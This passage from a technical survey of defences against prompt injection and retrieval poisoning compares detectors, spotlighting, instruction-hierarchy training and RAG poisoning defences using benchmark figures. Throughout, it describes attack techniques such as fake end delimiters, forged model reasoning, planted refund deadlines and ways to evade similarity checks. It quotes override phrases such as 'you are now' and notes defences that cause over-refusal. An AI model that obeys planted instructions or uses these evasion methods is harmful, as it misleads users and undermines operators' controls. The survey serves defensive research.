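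*SPILLWAY* (2026) rewrites tool outputs with fixed rules instead of a model, so an attacker has no guard model to fool. It removes fake role labels, text that addresses the agent about its task, and any claim that a payee's bank account has changed. The bank account rule is unusual because it targets a false statement. It would block a planted notice that redirects a payment, but also a genuine notice from a supplier who has changed banks. Another rule deletes the template that a benchmark wraps around its attacks, so a good score on that benchmark would overstate the protection elsewhere.

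Unlike most guards, *PISanitizer* (2025), a method for long documents, has a default prompt that tells a model to do whatever the text says, presumably to expose any planted instructions.

*AutoDojo* (2026) compares several of these defences on new agent tasks. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of tasks that an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed when there was no attack, and the second is the success rate of a fixed set of attacks.

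| Defence | GitHub tasks | Shopping | Daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% / 41.1% | 35% / 28.9% | 40% / 80.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 55% / 44.4% | 40% / 20.0% | 30% / 70.5% |
| PIGuard, another detector | 30% / 0.0% | 40% / 0.0% | 5% / 18.5% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 5% / 8.9% | 0% / 0.0% | 0% / 15.0% |
| DataFilter | 60% / 23.3% | 20% / 7.8% | 45% / 32.0% |

ProtectAI's classifier looked reasonable in Rai's test, with 7.0% false positives, but here it left the agent almost unable to work. An agent reads many tool outputs during one task, and a single wrongly blocked output may make the task fail. DataFilter left the agent much more useful, but let through far more attacks than the 2.2% in its own evaluation. All the completion rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 tasks per setting, so small differences between them mean little, but the drop under ProtectAI's classifier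 is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample.

### Screening what users type

Most of these experiments assume that the user is honest, but the layered framework that Ahmed and colleagues tested does not. Its first layer converts each user message to a standard form, decodes common disguises such as Base64, compares the result with a list of known attack phrases, and runs a trained classifier. It can then refuse the message, replace the suspicious words with a placeholder, or pass the message to the later checks with a warning.

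At the chosen threshold, the classifier caught 72.2% of attacks. Used alone, the message layer wrongly blocked or altered 5.1% of harmless questions. At a help desk that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day, that would affect about 510 of them. The estimate is rough because the test set had only 224 harmless questions, and the layer made mistakes on about 11. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. In the same test, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, with its default protection against injection, had a false positive rate of 8.4%.

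The rate may be higher for real customers. Ahmed and colleagues took their harmless questions from MS-MARCO, a dataset of Bing search queries, and people seldom tell a search engine to keep its answer short or leave something out. Their list of attack phrases also includes "you are now", which an attacker might use to give the assistant a new role, but a customer's message such as "You are now charging me twice a month" could also match it.

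Replacing words in a message may remove the evidence the customer is asking about. If he pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine, the assistant could tell him that a fraudulent email looks fine because a placeholder has replaced the signs of fraud.

Ahmed and colleagues don't report attack success separately for messages and documents, but their figures allow an estimate for messages. With only the message layer switched on, the overall success rate fell from 71.4% to 44.2%, a drop of 27.2 points. That layer never sees documents, so the whole drop must come from the 184 direct attacks among the 284 in the test set:

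27.2 × 284 / 184 ≈ 42 points.

If direct attacks also began at about 71%, then about 29% of them still succeeded. The same calculation doesn't work for the document layer, because it also labels the user's message and tells the model how much authority to give it. These figures are approximate. The attack samples add up to 2,240 when counted by source but 2,840 when counted by category.

With all three layers on, 32 attacks succeeded. Twelve used new phrasings that the message check missed, and five were spread over several messages, each harmless on its own. Eight came from documents that contained suggestions rather than orders, such as an FAQ entry that ended by proposing a different style of answer. The scanner for retrieved chunks looked only for explicit attempts to override instructions or change the assistant's role.

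### Which channel each method was tested on

In the table, "untested" means the experiment had no attacks or measurements for that channel. Results in different rows come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | User messages | Retrieved text or tool outputs |
|---|---|---|
| HTML sanitisation | Untested | ASR fell from 24.9% to 13.1% |
| Unicode normalisation | Part of the layered framework's message check, but untested separately | ASR fell from 23.2% to 7.8% for zero-width characters |
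| Perplexity filter | Untested in the poisoning benchmark | Almost no effect |
| Paraphrasing the question | Partial protection in an earlier study | Mixed effect, with some attacks more successful |
| GPT-4o-mini as instruction detector | Untested | ASR fell from 85% to 6% for commands, and from 97% to 94% for CorruptRAG |
| nokast-secureRAG | Untested | Flagged 99.4% of attacks and 2.6% of harmless texts; effect on ASR untested |
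| DataFilter | Untested | ASR fell from over 40% to 2.2% in its own evaluation |
| PromptArmor | Untested on AgentDojo | ASR fell from 54.5% to 0.0% on AgentDojo |
| CommandSans | Not established | No significant loss of usefulness on five benchmarks |
| Layered framework, message check | Caught 72.2% of attacks, with 5.1% false positives | Does not apply |
| Layered framework, chunk scanner | Does not apply | Untested separately, including false positives on ordinary documents |
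| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | Caught 97.5% of direct jailbreaks, with 1% false positives | Prevented 81.2% of attacks on AgentDojo, at a 3% cost in usefulness |

Prompt Guard 2 is the only detector in the table with a separate result for each channel, and Meta tested the two channels with different attacks. None of these experiments put the same sentence in a user's message and in a retrieved document to see whether a defence would allow it in the message and stop it in the document. Rai's pairs come closest, but both texts in each pair are documents.

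## Experiments with marking roles and training models to respect them

Cleaning and screening control which text reaches the model, but a planted command may still get through. Role separation is meant to let the model read the chunk containing that command without obeying it. Developers can try to do this by marking retrieved text so that it looks different from instructions. Companies that train models can also teach them what the marks mean, or build the distinction into how a model represents text.

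### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of marking a document. In each, a program changes the text before adding it to the prompt. The system prompt then describes the change and tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text. Applied to a sentence from the closed ticket about a double payment, the three forms look like this:

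| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | `The money came back once I sent a bank statement.` |
| Delimiting | `<<The money came back once I sent a bank statement.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^money^came^back^once^I^sent^a^bank^statement.` |
| Encoding (Base64) | `VGhlIG1vbmV5IGNhbWUgYmFjayBvbmNlIEkgc2VudCBhIGJhbmsgc3RhdGVtZW50Lg==` |

Delimiters mark only the start and end of a document, so an attacker who knows them can insert a fake end marker and make the text after it appear to be outside the document. Datamarking puts a marker between every two adjacent words. Encoding makes the whole document look different from the rest of the prompt, and the model has to decode it while doing its task.

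The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted command to forget the earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer, so a normal summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. Without a defence, GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed the planted command in roughly 50% to 60% of summaries. A warning in the system prompt hardly helped, and delimiters roughly halved the rate. With datamarking, the attack success rate was 3.1% for summaries and 8.0% for questions about a document. With encoding, it was 0.0% and 1.8%.

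Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them a lot because the model often decoded the text wrongly, though GPT-4 still performed adequately on most of the tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* also reports that Base64 can harm performance on some tasks, and proposes combining several encodings to avoid this. At a help desk, one wrongly decoded digit in a reference number could make an otherwise well-written answer wrong.

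An attacker who knows how the text is marked may be able to get around the marking. A command written without spaces would escape datamarking that only replaces spaces, so Hines and colleagues suggest inserting the marks at random positions. They also suggest using a new random mark for every prompt. If the mark is five characters drawn from a set of 20, an attacker would have one chance in 3.2 million of guessing it. A simple letter-swapping cipher such as ROT13 is a poor choice of encoding because applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker could plant a command already encoded this way, and the defence would turn it back into plain English.

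These results come from OpenAI models of 2023 or earlier, and the authors say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a later study of Google's model, offers an explanation. It describes a defence that inserts a control token every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of retrieved emails. The defence worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted command, while summaries stayed mostly as good as before. If that explanation is right, spotlighting is partly a form of sanitisation, because it makes commands harder for the model to recognise. It would do the same to a customer's legitimate request if a developer applied it to user messages.

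Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting only on documents, and Microsoft has since added it to Prompt Shields as an option. Their example prompts put the document in the system prompt, which normally has more authority than the user's message. The marks therefore had to stop the model from following instructions in a place where it would normally follow them.

### Separate slots for instructions and data

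*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving language models one slot for the instruction and another for the data. Phone companies had made a similar change. Old telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as voices, and people made free calls by imitating the tones, so the companies moved the signals to a separate channel.

StruQ has two parts. A front-end program joins the slots with reserved separators, and filters the data for text that could imitate them. The model then learns from ordinary examples and from examples with an extra instruction in the data slot. For instance, the instruction might be to summarise a ticket, and the ticket might end with a request for a poem. The training target is the summary alone. If *x* is the whole prompt and *y*₊ the desired answer, training minimises

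L = −log p(y₊ | x),

which simply makes the desired answer more probable.

On a Llama model, StruQ cut the success rate of every hand-written attack to below 2%. It was less effective against attacks optimised by a program. One of these, which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string, still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute this weakness to the training target. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers, so making the summary more likely does not necessarily make the poem much less likely. SecAlign trains on both answers, using a method called direct preference optimisation:

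L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] ).

Here *y*₋ is the answer to the planted instruction, π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the desired answer becomes more probable relative to the undesired one. A program can build the training pairs without human labelling by taking an instruction from one example, planting it in another and using the instruction's known answer as *y*₋.

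The next table shows how often the strongest optimised attack succeeded.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign did this without lowering the quality of ordinary answers in its evaluation. But the attack test used only 208 prompts, each with a planted command to print a fixed word. The command came at the end of the data, as in the training examples, so a model that had only learned to ignore the last instruction would also have done well.

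Neither StruQ nor SecAlign has a separate place for a chat user's messages. StruQ was designed for programs such as CV screeners, where the developer gives the only instruction and the user supplies the material to process. For Llama 3 Instruct, SecAlign put the trusted instruction in the system prompt and the untrusted data in the user's turn. For Mistral Instruct, it put both in the user's turn with only a space between them. If a help desk used a model trained this way, the customer's question would go in the part of the prompt where the model had learned to ignore instructions.

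### When a defence ignores the user

Researchers ran into this problem when they applied SecAlign to larger models and agents. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give an example in which a user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The system prompt contained several instructions, so the user's request came last. The model had learned to suppress whatever instruction came last, so it returned an empty answer.

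Meta-SecAlign puts external text in its own "input" role, separate from the system prompt and the user's message. The planted command comes at the start of the data in 45% of the training examples, so the model can no longer identify it by its position. The training answers also come from the model itself instead of an older one. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Both trained versions learned from their own answers.

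| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Commands always at the end in training | 15.5% | 0% |
| Commands at the start or the end | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The 0% in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. The third row is much better, but resistance to attacks can't explain why the trained model completed more tasks than the undefended one without attacks. The source of the training answers also mattered. With answers from an old OpenAI model, task completion was 15.5% even when the position of the commands varied.

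This recipe separates user messages from documents, but Chen and colleagues assume in their tests that the user is honest. They exclude direct injection and jailbreaks, so a help desk would need other evidence of how the recipe handles customers who try to override the developer's rules.

### Lower rank and no rank

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers both kinds of attacker. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the current order as system, developer, user and tool. The system message comes from the company that provides the model, and the tool message holds search results and other outside text.

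They also state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. Starting with the highest role, the model narrows the set:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves any answers, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

At the help desk, the customer's commands are valid but rank below the developer's, which rule out any answer that reveals another customer's details. The model follows the customer's request for a short reply that doesn't mention billing tickets, because many permitted answers fit it. If he asks for another customer's bank statement, the model drops the request because no permitted answer fits.

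The same rule gives a bad result for a document. Suppose the customer has said nothing about billing tickets, and the instruction not to mention them comes from a stranger's ticket. It contradicts neither the developer nor the customer. The intersection still contains answers, so the rule as written tells the model to obey the stranger. A document's instructions therefore need to have no rank at all, which means skipping the last step:

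B_tool = B_user.

The assistant can still use facts from the ticket, but the ticket's commands no longer restrict the answer. This matches the Model Spec's rule for tool outputs, since neither the developer nor the customer has given the ticket's author any authority. If the customer asks the assistant to follow the steps in a help article, that request belongs to the customer's part of the calculation.

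When a retrieved document's instructions conflict with those from a higher-ranked source, a model that ranks documents last gives the same answer as one that gives them no authority. A test made up only of conflicts therefore can't show whether a model ignores all instructions in documents or follows the ones that contradict no others. An attacker trying to hide a refund procedure or promote a website would plant harmless-looking instructions of the second kind.

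### Training on the hierarchy

In an early outside test, SecAlign evaluated GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI reportedly trained on the instruction hierarchy. With the instruction in the user's message and the attack in a tool's output, a simple command to ignore earlier instructions succeeded 1% of the time. That result covers only one easy attack on a 2024 model.

Guo and colleagues trained the more recent GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Each task has a simple rule in a higher-ranking message, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program that checks whether the answer obeys it. A second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the first model break the rule, tests it, and revises it based on the result. Because the rules are simple, a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model failed to respect the ranking than that the task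 was too hard.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection in agents | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, with hierarchy conflicts and injections | 88% | 91% |

The figures are robustness scores, so higher is better. Training raised them on both channels. The 100% is hard to interpret because the internal test is private and uses a fixed set of attacks, and the gain on the public test was only three points. The trained model also remained vulnerable to some attackers who could revise their attempts.

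Training on conflicts can make a model refuse too much. One group of tasks therefore consists of harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has declared not confidential, and refusing them counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the average score on tests of needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. The full training still lowered the share of chat answers that beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model, from 71% to 66%.

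Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking one helped the original GPT-5-Mini. On the trained version, prompt reminders like this brought small gains in robustness but larger losses in capability, and some made both worse. A marking technique that helped an older model may therefore not help a newer one.

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals, such as "explain the refund", and constraints, such as "in three sentences". They found that the training data from OpenAI and NVIDIA contains conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

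The dataset contains 9,544 examples of the missing kind, built from text-processing instructions. For example, the system message might tell the model to put tags around the user's message, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response wraps the user's instruction in tags without carrying it out. Code can produce the exact right and wrong answers, and training uses the same method as SecAlign.

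Their measure compares performance on the same kind of task with and without a conflict:

conflict resistance = A(conflict) / A(no conflict),

where A is the score on the higher-ranking task. Across four benchmarks, the training raised conflict resistance by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it, both current open models. The average score on eight tests without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for the first and fell by 1.1 for the second.

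The training examples contain only system and user messages, but the benchmarks also cover instructions in tool results. In one case, a software project's README file contained an instruction to run an installation command. Before training, Qwen tried to run it, but after training it summarised the project and asked the user first. Learning to treat a user's message as material to process seems to help with documents too. Chen and colleagues didn't test attacks tuned against their trained models. In a few cases, a model did better when instructions conflicted than when they didn't, which they regard as a sign of excessive caution.

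### Where the untrusted text goes

Sizhe Chen is the first author of StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and the study of goal conflicts, but the four papers put untrusted text in different places.

| Method | Attacks by users | Attacks in documents | Position of the untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Untested | Tested | System prompt |
| StruQ | Not distinguished from documents | Tested as data | Data slot |
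| SecAlign | Not distinguished from documents | Tested as data | User's turn in the two Instruct models |
| Meta-SecAlign | Excluded | Tested | Separate input role |
| IH-Challenge | Tested | Tested | User or tool message, by source |
| Goal-conflict training | Tested | Tested | User or tool message, by source |

In deployment, a model trained on the hierarchy can apply it only if the application labels its text correctly. An application that puts retrieved tickets in the user's message gives them the same rank as the customer's own text, so its developers would have to move the tickets to a tool or input role that the model has learned.

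### Putting the label on every token

Role tags normally mark where a message begins and ends, and the model has to keep track of which tag applies to the words in between. Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed instructional segment embeddings to make this easier. As Guo and colleagues describe the method, the model learns a vector for each role and adds it to the vector of every token in that role:

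e′(t, r) = e(t) + s(r),

where e(t) is the usual vector for token *t* and s(r) the vector for role *r*. The word "refund" would then have one representation in the customer's message and another in a retrieved ticket.

Segment embeddings resemble datamarking because they mark the whole text, but the application supplies them separately from the text, so an attacker can't write them into a document the way he could write a fake tag. The application must still assign the right role, and a developer who uses a hosted model through an API can't add the vectors. The SecAlign paper leaves out a comparison with segment embeddings because no official implementation was available.

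*ASIDE* (2025) also separates instructions from data in the model's architecture. This two-way division suits a document-processing program. For a help desk, the customer's message would have to count as an instruction, and the model would still need a way to rank it below the developer's instructions.

To test whether any of this works, researchers need a measure of separation. Zverev and colleagues proposed one that places the same short command, called a probe, first in the instruction and then in the data. The probe has an answer that is easy to recognise. For example, it might ask for the colour of grass in the middle of a task about refunds. The score is

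separation = (probes carried out in the instruction but not in the data) / (probes carried out in the instruction).

A model that obeys the probe in both places scores 0, and one that obeys it only in the instruction scores 1. The score is calculated only over probes that worked in the instruction, so a model gets no credit for ignoring commands it never follows. But a model that follows very few probes can still score well, so the share it follows in the instruction has to be reported with the score.

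This comes closer to the central question than the detector tests do, because the wording stays the same and only its position changes. Meta-SecAlign's evaluation includes SEP, the benchmark that Zverev and colleagues built for this purpose. Planted instructions succeeded 99.7% of the time on the undefended Llama 3.3 70B and 4.0% after training. This attack success rate differs from the separation score because it covers only cases where the command is in the data.

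### Whether models go by the tag

A model can pass such a test without relying on the label. *The Illusion of Role Separation*, a 2025 study, found that fine-tuned models can learn shortcuts based on a text's position, much as SecAlign's model learned to ignore the last instruction. Ye and colleagues examined models' internals to see which cues the models use.

Researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a role from a model's internal activity. They trained it on ordinary web passages, wrapping each in turn in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. Because the words stayed the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to real conversations and found that the way a text was written affected its rating more than its tags did. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, the classifier still rated the text as 76% to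 88% "user" on average across four models, and never more than 20% "tool".

Position had a similar effect on the system role. The further into the prompt a text appeared, the less the model represented it as a system instruction, and inserting system tags made no difference. This could weaken a developer's rule that comes after ten long chunks, even if the rule is correctly labelled.

These internal ratings also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a private file in web pages, keeping the command the same but varying the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 2% in the group that the model represented as least like user text and 70% in the group it represented as most like user text. Stating that the passage came from the user was enough to make the model represent it as more like user text.

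A second attack imitated the model's own reasoning. When an agent summarised a web page, ordinary planted commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model, while commands with forged reasoning succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. Forged reasoning also worked in users' messages that contained harmful requests. In those tests, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, but rewriting the forged reasoning in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

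This finding is a problem for the help desk because its closed tickets consist largely of customers' messages, so much of its store is written in the style of a user. The model may treat a ticket that says "please cancel my subscription" as a request from the person in the chat, even if the application has labelled it as a document and its author meant no harm.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection by memorising known attacks rather than by recognising roles. Their evidence that style can override tags is strong, but it does not by itself show that models rely on memorised attacks. SecAlign was trained only on simple attacks and still resisted optimised ones, and training on goal conflicts improved results on kinds of task that were not in the training data. Those gains are hard to explain if models only memorise attacks, though they could still depend on shortcuts,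 as the failure with the landlord's notice showed. The classifier results also come from only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and wording that resembles a user's may succeed partly because it is more persuasive.

Researchers could settle this directly by applying the classifiers to a model before and after hierarchy training. If the training taught the model to recognise roles, the model's internal representation of user-style text in a tool message should move towards "tool", and the text should also lose its influence on the answer. Ye and colleagues suggest using their classifiers to evaluate defences in this way.

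## Experiments with provenance, isolation and agreement between sources

A model that never follows instructions in a planted ticket could still repeat a false claim from it, such as telling a customer that refunds have a 24-hour deadline. Some defences therefore compare the retrieved passages with each other, trace an answer back to its source passage, or limit what untrusted text can affect, without relying on the model to recognise an attack.

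### Answering from each passage separately

When all the chunks share one prompt, a planted passage can discredit the others, as CorruptRAG's texts do. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage or small group of passages in a separate prompt. A planted passage then can't discredit passages outside its group.

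The system still has to combine the answers safely. One version extracts keywords from every answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count. It then puts the keywords with high counts into a final prompt that contains none of the retrieved passages.

Suppose the help desk retrieves ten passages about double payments, answers from each one separately, and keeps any keyword that appears in at least three answers.

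| Answer from a single passage | Two passages planted | Five passages planted |
|---|---|---|
| "Five working days" (correct) | 6 | 3 |
| "24 hours" (false) | 2 | 5 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 2 |
| Deadlines that reach the final prompt | Five working days | Both |

With two planted passages, the false deadline gets only two votes and drops out. With five, both deadlines reach the final prompt, and the model has no good way to choose between them. Raising the threshold to four would leave only the false deadline.

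Even two planted passages can sometimes succeed if a genuine passage happens to contain the same keyword. If the blogger's page mentions 24 hours for some other reason, that keyword gets three votes and is kept. Any guarantee has to account for such overlaps.

Another version of RobustRAG combines the model's predictions for each next token instead of its finished answers. If the system averages the predictions from ten prompts, each poisoned prompt can change a token's average probability by at most 0.1, so two can change it by at most 0.2.

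Larger groups let the model combine facts from several passages, but one bad passage then spoils more of the evidence. Ten passages in groups of two produce five answers, and two planted passages in different groups would corrupt two of the five.

Xiang and colleagues also calculate a certificate, a lower bound on the quality of an answer under attack. For a given question, the defence has "τ-robustness" if

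M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every answer r′ that the attacker can bring about.

Here *a* is the correct answer, M scores the quality of a response, and the attacker can insert up to k′ malicious passages. For short factual questions, M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so τ = 1 guarantees a correct answer. The attacker may know everything about the system and write anything in those passages, so the guarantee covers false statements as well as commands.

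On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could certify 38%. The undefended system answered 69% correctly and had no certified answers. The tests mostly used small attacks, such as one malicious passage among ten. RobustRAG also cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and planted commands from over 90% to about 10%. Many uncertified answers therefore probably stay correct under the attacks people actually try.

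Calculating a certificate requires knowing the correct answer and a limit on the number of malicious passages. A help desk knows neither when a customer asks a question, so the 38% is a measure of performance on a test set and can't be used to confirm any particular reply.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also requires useful passages to outnumber malicious ones. Genuine but irrelevant passages don't help. If eight of ten passages are genuine but only one of them explains refunds to a closed bank account, the two planted tickets outnumber it.

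### When similar passages are suspicious

RobustRAG treats agreement as evidence that an answer is right, whereas *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) treats very close similarity between texts as evidence of an attack. Someone who plants several texts to support one false answer tends to make them alike. On MS-MARCO, the average similarity was 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between genuine ones.

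The RAGDefender defence first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted. For questions that a single passage can answer, it divides the passages into two clusters and picks out the five most prominent terms. If more than half the passages contain most of those terms, it assumes the larger cluster is the planted one. Otherwise, it assumes the smaller one is. It then removes the estimated number of passages, starting with those that appear most often among the most similar pairs.

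RAGDefender makes no extra calls to a language model. It took an average of 0.77 seconds per question in one test, while RobustRAG took 9.55 seconds.

*TrustRAG* (2025) begins by clustering the passages and removing suspicious ones. The model then compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training and tries to resolve any conflicts. In TrustRAG's own tests, clustering mattered most when at least 80% of the passages were planted. The model's training knowledge and self-assessment helped most at 20%, when a planted passage has few or no other planted passages to cluster with.

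In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG, TrustRAG and a newer defence of their own. For each question, they planted one document optimised to survive reranking and paraphrasing. The table gives attack success rates from three studies.

| Study and conditions | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG and planted commands | Over 90% | About 10% | Untested | Untested |
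| Kim and colleagues, Natural Questions with Gemini, four planted passages for every genuine one | 89% | 69% | Untested | 2% |
| Yu and colleagues, average of five datasets, one planted document | 27.5% | 14.3% | 26.0% | Untested |

None of these studies tested TrustRAG and RAGDefender on the same attack, so the 26.0% and 2% figures don't show that RAGDefender is better. The attacks suited the two defences differently, because TrustRAG's clustering had only one planted document to find, while RAGDefender faced many similar ones.

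The test also made the genuine passages easy for RAGDefender to recognise. Each Natural Questions item came with one genuine passage that contained the answer and four that didn't, so the genuine passages had little in common. A help desk may hold dozens of genuine tickets that describe double payments in similar words, and RAGDefender could misclassify these as a planted group. Its method for single-passage questions also removes at least one passage every time, because neither of its two clusters can be empty. On the undisturbed test set, this reduced Gemini's accuracy by 2% and caused no measurable drop for the other models.

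An attacker who knows about RAGDefender can make the planted passages less alike. In one such test on MS-MARCO, RAGDefender still reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 15%. It did much worse when Kim and colleagues added it to BlendedRAG, a system that combines several search methods. With six planted passages for every genuine one, 78% of attacks on MS-MARCO succeeded, down from 87%.

TrustRAG's second stage has a different weakness at a help desk, because a language model may know who sang a famous song but is unlikely to know a company's refund deadline.

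Detectors that look for unusual retrieval scores also fail when planted text fills the results. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, set two such detectors to flag about 1% of clean results. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, each caught 59 of the 60 attacks that had produced the attacker's answer. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96, because the results contained no genuine passages for the planted ones to differ from.

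### Errors that a defence introduces

Dahal and Xiong also argue that attack success rates give an incomplete picture of a defence. Their study, from October 2026, saves four answers to every question, with and without planted passages and with and without the defence. Suppose P is the share of questions where the defence removes the attacker's answer from the response, and J the share where the attacker's answer appears only after the defence is switched on. The net benefit is

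N = P − J.

A study that counts only prevented attacks reports P. Comparing the overall success rate before and after gives N, which accounts for the new errors but doesn't show how many there are.

With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the number of responses containing it stayed at 60. With five planted passages per question, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 65 responses and introduced it into one, so the number fell from 96 to 32.

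These totals come from searching each response for the attacker's answer. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 responses that had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented attacks but only 6 of the 20 new errors. In the other 14 responses counted as new errors, TrustRAG mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it.

A language model then judged whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. The table gives results for 100 questions from each collection, with one planted passage per question.

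| Defence | HotpotQA, mentions false answer | HotpotQA, endorses it | Natural Questions, mentions false answer | Natural Questions, endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| A warning in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On Natural Questions, RobustRAG looks slightly better than TrustRAG when the score counts mentions, but TrustRAG is clearly better when it counts endorsements. On HotpotQA, the two tie on mentions and TrustRAG has a large lead on endorsements. A prompt warning the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made the attack more successful by either measure.

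TrustRAG's low endorsement rate doesn't mean that its answers are useful. On 200 HotpotQA questions without an attack, the judge gave no definite verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct. The judge also gave no definite verdict on some of the responses in the table, so a response not counted as an endorsement isn't necessarily safe. Where the judge did give a definite verdict on endorsement, it matched the human judgement for 64 of the 69 responses checked.

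The rankings apply to adapted versions of the defences, and small details of the code can affect the results. An early version of the experiment saved only the first line of RobustRAG's final answer, which made its HotpotQA count 23 instead of 60.

Kim and colleagues also counted any response that contained the attacker's answer, so some of the 69% they report for RobustRAG could mention the false answer without accepting it. This matters less for RAGDefender, since only 2% of its responses mentioned the false answer.

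### Citing sources and tracing errors

Attribution-gated answering, the citation rule that Guo and Wei combined with text cleaning, can block a claim that no retrieved passage supports. But if a planted ticket contains a false deadline, the answer can cite that ticket and satisfy the rule.

The company therefore has to decide which documents count as acceptable sources. It could let the assistant cite help articles, but not customers' tickets, for refund rules. The planted ticket could then no longer support the 24-hour deadline. But the assistant would also have to say it didn't know when a true answer existed only in a ticket.

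A citation helps an investigator only if it identifies the text that influenced the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked a model to name the passages it had used for answers that an attack had corrupted. With one form of the PoisonedRAG attack, the model omitted 19.4% of the planted texts on Natural Questions and 33.3% on MS-MARCO. It may have omitted some because the planted texts repeat each other, but an investigator who deleted only the cited texts would leave the others in the store.

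Their own method, RAGForensics, starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It works as follows:

1. The system retrieves the top k passages for the user's question again.
2. A language model reads each passage separately and judges whether it encourages the reported answer.
3. The system removes any passage that does, and retrieves again to fill the gaps.
4. It stops when it has k passages that don't encourage the reported answer.

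Repeating the search matters because removing five planted tickets may bring up a sixth. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of three attacks on three collections, RAGForensics wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine passages it examined and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. Error rates stayed low when attackers included the correct answer in the text or added a sentence claiming that the text supported it.

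The next table covers questions on which every attack had originally succeeded. The ranges cover the three attacks.

| Collection | ASR with RobustRAG | ASR after removing traced texts | Correct answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 28–50% | 0% | 52–56% |
| HotpotQA | 54–82% | 6–12% | 40–54% |
| MS-MARCO | 14–38% | 0% | 80–84% |

The comparison favours RAGForensics because it starts with a known wrong answer, while RobustRAG has to protect the first person who asks. The RAGForensics results also show that removing the attacker's text often isn't enough to produce a correct answer, since the document store may lack a good passage or the model may fail to use it.

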